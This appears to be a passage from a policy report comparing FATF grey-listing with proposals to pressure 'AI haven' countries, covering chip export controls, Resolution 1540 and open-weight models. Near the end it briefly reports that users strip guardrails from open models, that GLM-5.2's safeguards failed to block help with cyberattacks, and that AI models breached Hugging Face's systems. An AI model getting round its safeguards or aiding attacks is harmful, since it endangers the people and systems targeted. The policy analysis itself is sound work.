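A country can stay on the grey list for reasons unrelated to its efforts. FATF decided in 2014 that Syria had substantially completed its plan, but the war made a visit too dangerous. FATF can also be patient with countries that do little. In October 2025 it reported that South Sudan had missed every deadline and made only limited progress, but a year later the country was still on the grey list rather than the black list. Vietnam may be closer to an escalation. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that FATF had put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

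### Why banks react

Some national laws require banks to act on FATF's lists. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British banks and other regulated businesses must apply enhanced due diligence to anyone established in a blacklisted country. Until 30 June 2026, British law required this for grey-listed countries too.

Grey-listing can make a country's customers less profitable for foreign banks, even though FATF doesn't ask for enhanced checks on grey-listed countries and opposes cutting off entire classes of customers. A bank in Nairobi that makes payments in dollars usually needs an account with a bank in New York, and the New York bank risks a large fine if illicit money passes through that account. In October 2024, for instance, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion over its failures to stop money laundering.

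Suppose the New York bank earns $100,000 a year from the Nairobi bank's account and spends $60,000 checking the payments. If Kenya's listing doubles the cost of the checks, the New York bank loses $20,000 a year on the account. It can then raise its fees or close the account. Importers in Kenya would pay more for their transfers even if they had never broken a rule, and they might well complain to their government.

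FATF relies on pressure from financial markets. It says on its website that public warnings push countries to fix their problems "in order to maintain their position in the global economy". Political scientist Julia Morse calls the process "market enforcement", because banks and investors impose penalties that FATF can't.

### How much a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). Using quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, they found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when FATF grey-listed a country. They used a statistical technique called lasso to choose which other influences on foreign investment, such as growth, exchange rates and American interest rates, to control for.

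The 7.6 per cent figure is a share of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year produces about $25 billion a quarter, so its inflows would fall by about $1.9 billion a quarter. The paper's charts also show inflows recovering after an initial plunge. The figure therefore does not mean that a listed country loses 7.6 per cent of its annual GDP every year it stays on the list.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same country. They tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from changes that banks had already made during the evaluation. As a check, they compared flows just before and just after the publication date and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The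 losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. After removal from the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are quicker to end a relationship than to rebuild one.

This second estimate is probably a better guide to the effect of listing itself. FATF lists countries with weak controls, and those countries often have other problems that would drive investors away anyway. Kida and Paetzold adjusted for many of these problems, but they also found money leaving several quarters before the announcement, which suggests local investors already knew trouble was coming.

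Earlier studies disagreed about whether listing had any effect. Kida and Paetzold report that Robert Kudrle found little systematic effect on bank flows to 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, though FATF began its current listing process only in 2007. Morse studied 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, ten of them grey-listed, and found that listing reduced bank inflows by about 15 or 16 per cent. Payment records from 2004 to 2014 show that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from the rest of the world, with no consistent change in the payments they sent. The evidence that listing has a real financial cost is fairly strong, but the size of that cost is uncertain.

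### Whether countries change their laws

In a 2019 article in *International Organization*, Morse also tested whether listing speeds up new laws. She compared how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF recommends, and found that listed countries did so sooner. This is better evidence than a count of reforms, since many countries were passing such laws anyway. But listed countries also get more attention and technical help from FATF's experts, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the banks.

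According to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence office, SAMIFIN, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories by October 2024 and publicly identified 112 of them. Of those 112, 85 (76 per cent) had since made the necessary reforms and left the process. But FATF itself decides when a country has done enough, and these figures can't show what the countries would have done without being listed.

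Pakistan is a clearer example of pressure changing what a government does. FATF put it on the grey list in June 2018, largely over terrorist financing. In February 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In 2022 another court imprisoned Sajid Mir, an alleged planner of those attacks who Pakistani officials had claimed was dead. FATF removed Pakistan from the list that October. The timing of the convictions suggests that the listing contributed, although Pakistan's need for foreign loans and better relations with Washington also played a part.

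Pressure has worked less well on the blacklisted countries. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* records that Iran reported to FATF four times in 2024 and 2025 with no material change in the status of its action plan. North Korea has faced countermeasures since 2011. American and UN sanctions had already cut both countries off from most international banking, so they had little left to lose from a bad rating.

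### Laws on paper

Critics say that governments pass laws to get off the list and then don't use them. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue in a 2025 study, cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. FATF's own figures partly support the critics. It reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many were still failing to act on them. Its 2025 review found that nearly 70 per cent of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing.

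FATF's Recommendations require company-formation agents to establish who their customers are, because criminals can use a company with no traceable owner to hide money. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested agents directly, without going through governments, and describe the results in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 agents in 182 countries. Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none at all.

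The researchers randomly varied the emails to see what would change the answers. Mentioning the international rules made agents no more likely to ask for proper identification, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra to avoid the rules made them much less likely to ask.

Agents in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The havens had been under international pressure for years, so this result is consistent with pressure working on the countries it targets. But it also suggests that the pressure was aimed at the wrong places. The researchers did not complete the purchases, so some agents might have asked for documents later. The experiment is also more than a decade old, and Britain has since created a public register of company owners.

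FATF has responded by giving more weight to results. It began grading effectiveness in 2013, and its latest round of evaluations, which started in 2024 and is supposed to take six years, goes further. According to FATF (2022), each country has three years to fix the main problems and faces escalating measures if it fails. This should make it harder to satisfy FATF by passing laws and not using them. But governments can also game measures of effectiveness. A country that needs to show more prosecutions can charge many minor offenders and leave the powerful ones alone.

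### Charities and poor countries

A government can use FATF's standards as an excuse to harass its critics. In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office ordered banks to hand over information on dozens of charities, media organisations and individuals, many of whom had criticised the government. UN human rights experts accused Serbia of misusing its laws against terrorist financing. Banks can also harm charities without government encouragement, because an aid group that sends cash to Syria or Yemen is a risky customer that brings in little profit.

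FATF has tried to limit both problems. In 2023 it revised its Recommendation on charities to focus governments on those at real risk of abuse by terrorists. It also agreed new procedures to help stop governments from misapplying such measures (FATF 2025). In June 2026 it added a humanitarian exemption to its Recommendation on freezing terrorists' assets, so that sanctions don't block aid. These changes give charities stronger arguments against a hostile regulator. They will probably do less to persuade banks, which still have to pay the fine if a payment goes wrong.

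Poor countries are more likely to end up on the grey list and less able to get off it. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, reports that 43 per cent of FATF members achieved a high or substantial level of effectiveness in the last completed round, compared with 14 per cent of the members of regional bodies. It adds that the officials who should be carrying out reforms often spend their time writing reports for FATF instead. Lagarda and Verastegui review research that associates listing with lower development aid and less lending from international institutions, so poor countries may lose public funding as well as private investment.

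In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on larger financial centres (FATF 2024). It raised the threshold for priority review from $5 billion to $10 billion in cash and deposits. It also said it would not prioritise any country on the UN's list of least developed countries unless it agreed that the country posed a significant risk. Such a country could have two years instead of one to make improvements. FATF expected the reform to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

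It is too early to tell whether that will happen, because the new criteria apply only to the latest evaluations. Six of the 18 countries on the grey list after the October 2026 meeting were on the UN's list of least developed countries at the time: Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. FATF based their listings on evaluations from before the reform. Britain's decision to stop requiring enhanced checks on grey-listed countries may help them sooner, because it removes a direct legal reason for British banks to treat all customers from these countries as suspect.

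### Powerful members

Many critics also doubt that FATF treats countries equally. It has never listed a G7 country, though it has grey-listed some of its other members, including Turkey from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 until October 2025 (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2025).

For years the United States had no general system for recording who owned companies, and in 2016 FATF gave it the lowest grade for this. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. FATF's procedures allow members to raise such a reversal, but company ownership is not among the six core Recommendations, so a country can be very weak in this area and still be far from a referral. The grades that trigger a referral are the same for rich and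 poor countries, but the choice of core Recommendations favours rich countries that sell anonymous companies and do most other things well.

Political rivalries also influence which countries get nominated. The United States and several European governments pushed for Pakistan's listing in 2018, and China and Saudi Arabia dropped their initial objections. India's foreign minister said in 2021 that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan's problems were real, so the listing was probably justified, but his remark made it easier for Pakistani politicians to dismiss the process as an Indian campaign.

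Russia's case shows how FATF's consensus rule can protect a large country. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension remains in force. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but Russia is on neither the blacklist nor the grey list. The suspension keeps Russian officials out of FATF meetings but does not require banks to treat Russian customers differently.

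FATF has tried to give countries outside it more influence. Jamaica and Nigeria now attend its meetings as guests in their own right, and in June 2026 the heads of the regional bodies joined a new group that advises on strategy. The 2024 criteria also give priority to any FATF member with poor results, regardless of the size of its financial sector. Members of the regional bodies still cannot vote on which countries are listed unless they also belong to FATF, although most listed countries are members of those bodies.

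## Could similar pressure work on countries that become AI havens?

FATF's warnings hurt because almost every country needs foreign banks. The nearest equivalents for AI are advanced chips, which a few countries supply, and access to customers in large markets. Withholding chips could put real pressure on a country that wants to host data centres, but would put much less on one that only lets brokers register companies there.

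### What would make a country an AI haven

Weak law or weak enforcement could make a country an AI haven in at least four ways.

| What the country does | Who would use it | What other countries could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Lets data centres rent out compute without checking customers | Developers without a licence at home | New chips |
| Fails to control re-exports of chips | Brokers and smugglers | New chips, trade privileges |
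| Joins a treaty but passes no implementing law | Local developers | Market access, chips |
| Welcomes developers that other countries have barred | Developers that relocate | Customers, chips, investment |

A country can be a haven whatever its government's motives. An honest government with poor customs records might lose more chips than a corrupt one with a small port. But the right remedy depends on those motives, because pressure can't supply records or inspectors that a government doesn't have. A government's response to a specific lead from another country, such as the serial numbers of missing servers, can help show whether it is willing to act.

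### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would audit how countries regulate AI and certify the countries, not companies or models. Its auditors would check whether a country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them, and would probably measure results, as FATF does. The proposal leaves out military AI, where the team expected slower progress.

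They sketch three kinds of licence that a country might have to require. The first would cover models above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. The second would cover companies that train large models. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not rent compute to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

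Member countries would enforce the standards through their own trade laws. They would refuse imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's rating, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe their planes were. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored the rating that September.

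### Why a government might join

Suppose a country earns $2 billion a year from data centres whose operators do little to check their customers. If certification required checks, the country would lose $500 million a year from customers who left, and it would spend another $50 million a year on regulators. Certification would therefore cost the country $550 million a year.

The other $1.5 billion comes from ordinary customers. If more than 37 per cent of it (550/1,500) depends on chips or customers from member countries, the government loses less by joining than by staying out. With only a few small members, the share might be 20 per cent, and the country would stay out. If a large market joined and raised the share to 60 per cent, staying out would cost $900 million a year. Each new member therefore raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries.

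Members would still be tempted to cheat, because a chip-making country would gain by selling to a haven while everyone else refused. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments wanting to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules. They concede that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if a key market left, others might follow.

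The reward for joining is also uncertain. A country would probably need certification to receive chips, but exporters would keep their other political conditions, so the country in the example might pay $550 million a year and still not get the chips. It would have more reason to join if members promised to supply certified countries unless they had a specific reason to refuse.

The team cites a 2022 review of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that trade links make treaties more effective. The review found that treaties about trade and finance usually achieved their aims and that most others did not. This only weakly supports adding trade penalties to a safety agreement, which is a different kind of treaty. But the review also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that might make the other treaties more effective.

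### Problems with certification

The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Port officials can turn away a ship from a country with poor safety supervision, but customs officers can't tell whether a car's designers used a model from an uncertified country. Anyone can reach such a model over the internet unless governments block it. Trager and colleagues discuss supply-chain audits and marking digital files, but accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Most of the pressure would therefore have to come from withholding chips.

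World trade rules allow restrictions for safety and national security, within limits. The team argues that certification would qualify if members didn't use it for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A published standard applied to every country would help members defend certification. In 2022, a World Trade Organization panel rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its steel tariffs.

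Auditors also need a standard to audit against. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description or on the type of content a model produces. A country could therefore have a serious AI law and still be unable to tell which models needed a licence under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

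Huw Roberts and three colleagues argued in *International Affairs* in 2024 that competition between states made a new central body unlikely, and that strengthening existing institutions was more realistic. Events so far support them. Under the 2023 proposal, a global summit would start the process and governments would agree on the structure within six months. Governments have since held four AI summits without creating such a body.

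### The five countries in the American rule

The nearest real case is one half of the rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026, which enforces American policy rather than a treaty. Since 19 November, it has required companies to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Officials consider applications case by case.

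Chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the seller meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the American export system. One government can therefore make both of the threats that the 2023 proposal would have a group of certified countries make.

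The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that Washington blacklisted the same month. In *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, Ang (2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed's regional subsidiaries passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which the company denies. But the Commerce Department had itself created an opening for Chinese firms abroad when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026).

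### How the Southeast Asian governments responded

Singapore's government defended its record, calling the country a "trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and saying it did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the government is also looking for ways to secure "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses.

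Singapore has some evidence in its favour. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Trade figures can also exaggerate its role. Nvidia billed about 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore in the year to January 2025 but shipped less than 2 per cent of its sales there. Far fewer of Nvidia's chips therefore pass through Singapore than the billing figure suggests, but a company there can still arrange an illegal sale of chips that never enter the country.

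Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting industry. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there at the FBI's request. Ang reports that they found unused server racks without the expected chips, which suggested that nobody had installed the chips there.

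Malaysia has the most to lose, because its data-centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). That is roughly $20 billion a year in an economy of just over $400 billion, though companies may not spend everything they have announced. Within two days of the rule's filing, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators that they should comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially explained its requirements.

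Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country, and exporters must give 30 days' notice. Prosecutors can charge anyone who ships these chips without a permit, but smugglers won't apply for one, and officials can't learn from export permits who bought the chips that came in.

On 1 December, Johari said that Malaysia lacked proper records of chip customers and had asked the United States for importers' names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia had therefore had a law against illegal re-exports for more than a year without knowing whom to check. An FATF-style evaluation would probably have rated its law much higher than its results.

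The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar limits on Chinese and other investors. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he described the American condition as a requirement that chips made by American companies in Malaysia go only to the United States. The November rule instead restricts chips going into Malaysia and exempts qualifying American buyers. He may have been describing a separate demand in trade talks, but his account shows how unclear the American conditions had become two weeks after the rule took effect.

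It is too early to say whether the rule has reduced smuggling. Malaysia began an inquiry with customs officials, and Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that a deputy minister had promised to review shipments. But the trade ministry had announced checks on 13 November, three days before BIS filed the rule, and Indonesia's raid was even earlier. The Megaspeed scandal and American requests for help probably prompted some of this work. Thailand's promise of closer scrutiny and Malaysia's instructions to data centres are better evidence of the rule's influence, though neither has yet led to anyone being caught.

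### How the rule compares with FATF

| Question | FATF | Certification proposal | Five-country rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Member governments together | International body, working with national regulators | The United States |
| How does it assess a country? | Outside experts grade laws and results | Auditors check laws and enforcement | The Commerce Secretary decides that the risk is too high |
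| How does a country get off the list? | Completes an agreed plan and passes a visit | Meets the standard | Persuades the United States to amend its rule |
| Who bears the main cost? | Banks' customers in the listed country | Companies in uncertified countries | Chip buyers in the five countries, except qualifying American firms |

FATF normally gives a government a year to improve before listing the country. Johnson explains that BIS used a procedure that let it act without first taking public comments. Its rule took effect three days after filing, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Acting quickly helps because a year's warning would give smugglers time to stockpile. A treaty body could impose temporary controls immediately and then carry out a proper evaluation. The controls would lapse if it didn't finish on time.

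With a shared standard, governments would also know what they had to fix. Malaysia's permit rule did not keep it off the American list, and all five countries face the same licence requirement however good their laws are. A Malaysian official who wants more money for customs inspectors could more easily persuade the finance ministry if both knew that 20 inspectors and a customer register would be enough to end the restrictions.

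The cost depends partly on a company's nationality. Suppose a Malaysian operator has to wait three months for a licence to receive 10,000 H100s. If it could have rented them all out at $3 an hour each, it would lose about $65 million in revenue. A nearby American competitor could receive its chips without waiting. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for guidance and support for companies that now need licences.

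A reasonable security argument for the exception is that American authorities can more easily punish a company headquartered in the United States. But an American headquarters doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the largest alleged smuggling case, the accused include a co-founder of an American server maker. Other governments could fairly suspect that the rule is also meant to help American cloud companies. Under a treaty, the exception should depend on accepting inspection and keeping customer records, which a Malaysian company could do as well as an American one.

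### When withholding chips would work

Pressure through chips can work only if the government wants more chips than it can get elsewhere, as Malaysia clearly does. A country that earns its money from registering shell companies may not want any, so other governments would have to act against its banks or company agents instead. This is one reason chips give less leverage than banking, which every importer and exporter needs.

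Chips also last for years. A bank can stop a payment the same day, but a haven that loses its chip supply can keep using the machines it has. If it normally replaces a fifth of them each year, it will have 80 per cent left after one year and 60 per cent after two. A haven with 29,000 H100s could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP in the first year. Withholding chips therefore works better for stopping a haven from growing than for shutting down one that already has large data centres. Suppliers could add pressure by refusing spare parts and software updates, but an inspection agreement at the time of sale would be more useful.

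Chinese supply is a more serious threat to this strategy. In May 2025 BIS warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 of them, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The episode suggests that American pressure could still discourage a government from turning to China when Chinese chips were inferior and scarce, but this will become harder as the chips improve. In the earlier example, if Chinese suppliers could replace enough chips to cut the dependent share of income from 60 to 30 per cent, the government would do better to stay uncertified.

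The best way to keep better Chinese chips from giving havens another source is to have China join the United States in selling only to certified countries. China would have little reason to join if the United States could change the standards alone. It might accept a system that treated Chinese and American customers alike and gave it a say in the standards, particularly if it also feared a dangerous model in a third country.

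A haven may also have a powerful protector that can supply chips, buy its services or block a decision against it. FATF suspended Russia's membership over the war in Ukraine but has not put it on either of its current lists. An AI body would find it at least as hard to act against China or the United States, or a close partner that either was determined to protect. Making enforcement a condition of certification helps only if members would cut off a great power that broke the rule, and few could bear the consequences.

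Trager and colleagues would reserve influence for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, for example through seats on the governing board. They would also leave the monitoring of leading companies to their own governments, to keep trade secrets from foreign inspectors. This would make the system easier for great powers to accept, but small countries' companies would face more independent checks than the companies most able to build a dangerous model.

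Voting rules like those suggested for a treaty's company blacklist, which give the government concerned no vote, could at least make it harder for a great power to protect a smaller haven. The great power could still ignore the result and keep supplying its partner, but it would have to do so openly. If the United States and China both belonged to the treaty, each would have a strong reason to expose havens that the other protected.

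### Help with enforcement and access to chips

Threatening a government achieves nothing if it can't comply. Malaysia's request for importers' names would be easy to meet, since sellers already know their direct customers. The names would not identify every later buyer, but they would give Malaysian inspectors a place to start. A treaty could require exporting countries to send these records automatically and limit how officials use them.

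Small countries may also need technical staff. Under the 2023 proposal, the international organisation would monitor companies for any government that asked, while that government kept the power to punish them. This would spare countries the cost of building their own technical agency. In aviation, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training in Kyrgyzstan after an international audit in 2016 found a serious safety problem. Technical help would do little if a minister owned the suspect data centre, so auditors would still need to check whether the government prosecuted violations.

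Access to chips can also be a reward. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the AI Diffusion Rule was partly meant to offer access to large clusters of advanced chips to destinations that accepted security conditions. Individual deals offer some evidence that such rewards can change behaviour. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment while seeking closer ties with American suppliers, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

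G42 also wanted Microsoft's money, so access to chips was not its only motive. And a bilateral reward is easy to withdraw. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule before most companies had to comply. A government that had hired inspectors to qualify for better access would have received nothing in return. A treaty should guarantee certified countries faster approval for several years, unless auditors find a serious violation.

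## Which actors would these tools fail to reach?

Licences, fines, blacklists and chip controls work on organisations that need something a government can withhold, such as a permit, a bank account or a shipment of new chips. Criminal and armed groups need few of these things, and people who download an open-weight model need none. If a firm's own government protects it or gives it orders, enforcement against the firm turns into a dispute between states.

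### A private group with a nerve agent

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect whose leader preached that the world was about to end, made the nerve agent sarin in the early 1990s. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was easy to find. It had registered as a religious corporation in 1989, owned land and companies, and had about 10,000 members in Japan. Neighbours of its compound near Mount Fuji complained of fumes in July 1994, and police later found traces of a sarin by-product in the soil. But Japan had no law against making sarin. It had signed but not yet ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, and police were wary of seeming to persecute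 a religion. They raided the compound two days after the subway attack. Parliament banned chemical weapons within weeks, and in 2018 Japan executed the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, and 12 of his followers.

The kind of criminal law the Convention requires might have let police act on the soil samples months earlier. Declarations and routine inspections would have helped much less, because a group planning mass murder would not declare its factory. CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) draws a similar lesson from illicit trading networks. Companies in a country can contribute to weapons programmes without its officials knowing, so the country needs to do much more than pass a law.

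### Resolution 1540

In April 2004, two months after A. Q. Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council tried to close such gaps in all countries at once. *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids every state to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also enforce laws against anyone who makes, acquires, moves or uses these weapons, or who assists or finances such work. They must secure related materials and control their export. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members, including those that have not joined the weapons treaties.

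Governments had six months to report on their laws to the 1540 Committee, which consists of the Security Council's members and monitors the resolution. Twenty-one years later, the 1540 Committee (2025) had received reports from 185 of the 193 UN members, but voluntary action plans from only 39. Governments asked for help just five times in the year to October 2025, although 46 states and 20 organisations had offered it.

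A report to the committee is weak evidence of enforcement. By March 2026, 157 states had named a contact person for Resolution 1540, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). But the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a 2020 survey in which researchers reached the contacts of 105 states and got 34 replies. Many of the contacts were unsure what their job was. UNODA also reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have passed export control laws, which the resolution has required since 2004.

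Part of the problem is the resolution itself, which requires "appropriate effective" laws without defining either word and provides no sanctions for states that ignore it. The committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government that hasn't invited them, according to the Stimson Center. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled in March, according to Security Council Report (2026), a group that follows the Council's work. The committee approved its first technical guide for governments, on export controls, in 2025, 14 years after the Council suggested one.

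### Could the Council do the same for AI?

Resolution 1540 already covers anyone who uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, because it applies whatever tools they use. It is less clear that the resolution requires states to control the model itself. Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the resolution doesn't account for intangible AI technology with both civilian and military uses. But the resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology that could be used to design these weapons, if it is on a national control list. A government could therefore list a specialised biological model and apply its existing export law. It would have more trouble listing a general chatbot that can also answer questions about biology.

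A new Security Council resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026, concludes that these five lack the consensus even to create a Council body on AI. It adds that the Council has barely considered when an AI danger would count as a threat to peace, a finding it must make before it can bind anyone. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the Council expressed deep concern in the same month about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, but it did so in a presidential statement, which creates no legal duties.

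Many governments would also object to the Council making law for them. India raised this objection in 2004 and asked who would "monitor the monitors". The objection would be stronger for AI than for nerve gas, because almost every business uses AI.

Still, a narrow Security Council resolution is plausible. It could require every state to criminalize using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, or supplying a model for that purpose. Neither the United States nor China would lose anything by this. The Council can also act quickly after a shock. It adopted a binding resolution on terrorist financing 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A resolution limiting AI training is much less likely, since the United States and China have the most to lose from it and either could veto it.

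Even a good resolution would achieve little where an armed group controls the territory and police can't enter. It would help most against a group like Aum, which operated under a functioning government.

A criminal group would probably not train its own frontier model, because of the cost. Stealing or downloading one would be easier. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and says that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates or a disloyal employee. A treaty could therefore do more about criminals by making developers protect their models than by threatening the criminals with fines.

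### After the files are public

A downloaded model is harder to control because no one has to break in to get it. Governments can license or punish the developer that publishes the model's parameters, order websites to stop hosting the files, and prosecute people who misuse the model. But existing copies remain after a takedown, and prosecution usually comes after the harm and only if police can identify the person responsible. Someone who modifies and republishes a model is also releasing one, but may have used far too little compute to reach any licensing threshold.

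A developer can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove these guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Some models have weak guardrails to begin with. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models.

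How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score and measures how long the best open model takes to match earlier closed ones. The table adds estimates for hacking ability from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Source | Published | Ability | How far open models trail |
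|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and that developers of closed models don't always release their most capable ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model at the time.

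Even so, governments may have only about half a year between the first sign of a dangerous ability in a closed model and the day anyone can download an open model with similar ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A gap of four to seven months would put similar ability in open models between August and November. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

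Blacklisting the developer didn't prevent this. The GLM models come from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which released what was probably the world's most capable open model seventeen months after it was blacklisted.

Controls on release also hinder defenders, who use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, Delangue about technology companies and Papadatos about hospitals, which adapt much more slowly.

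A treaty could use the gap between closed and open models as a warning period. If tests showed that a closed model could do serious damage, parties could require any open model approaching the same level to pass safety tests before release. This would not affect most open models. But it would work only if the main open developers' home countries took part, and nearly all of those developers are Chinese. The White House's voluntary review doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web.

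### How fast the compute requirement falls

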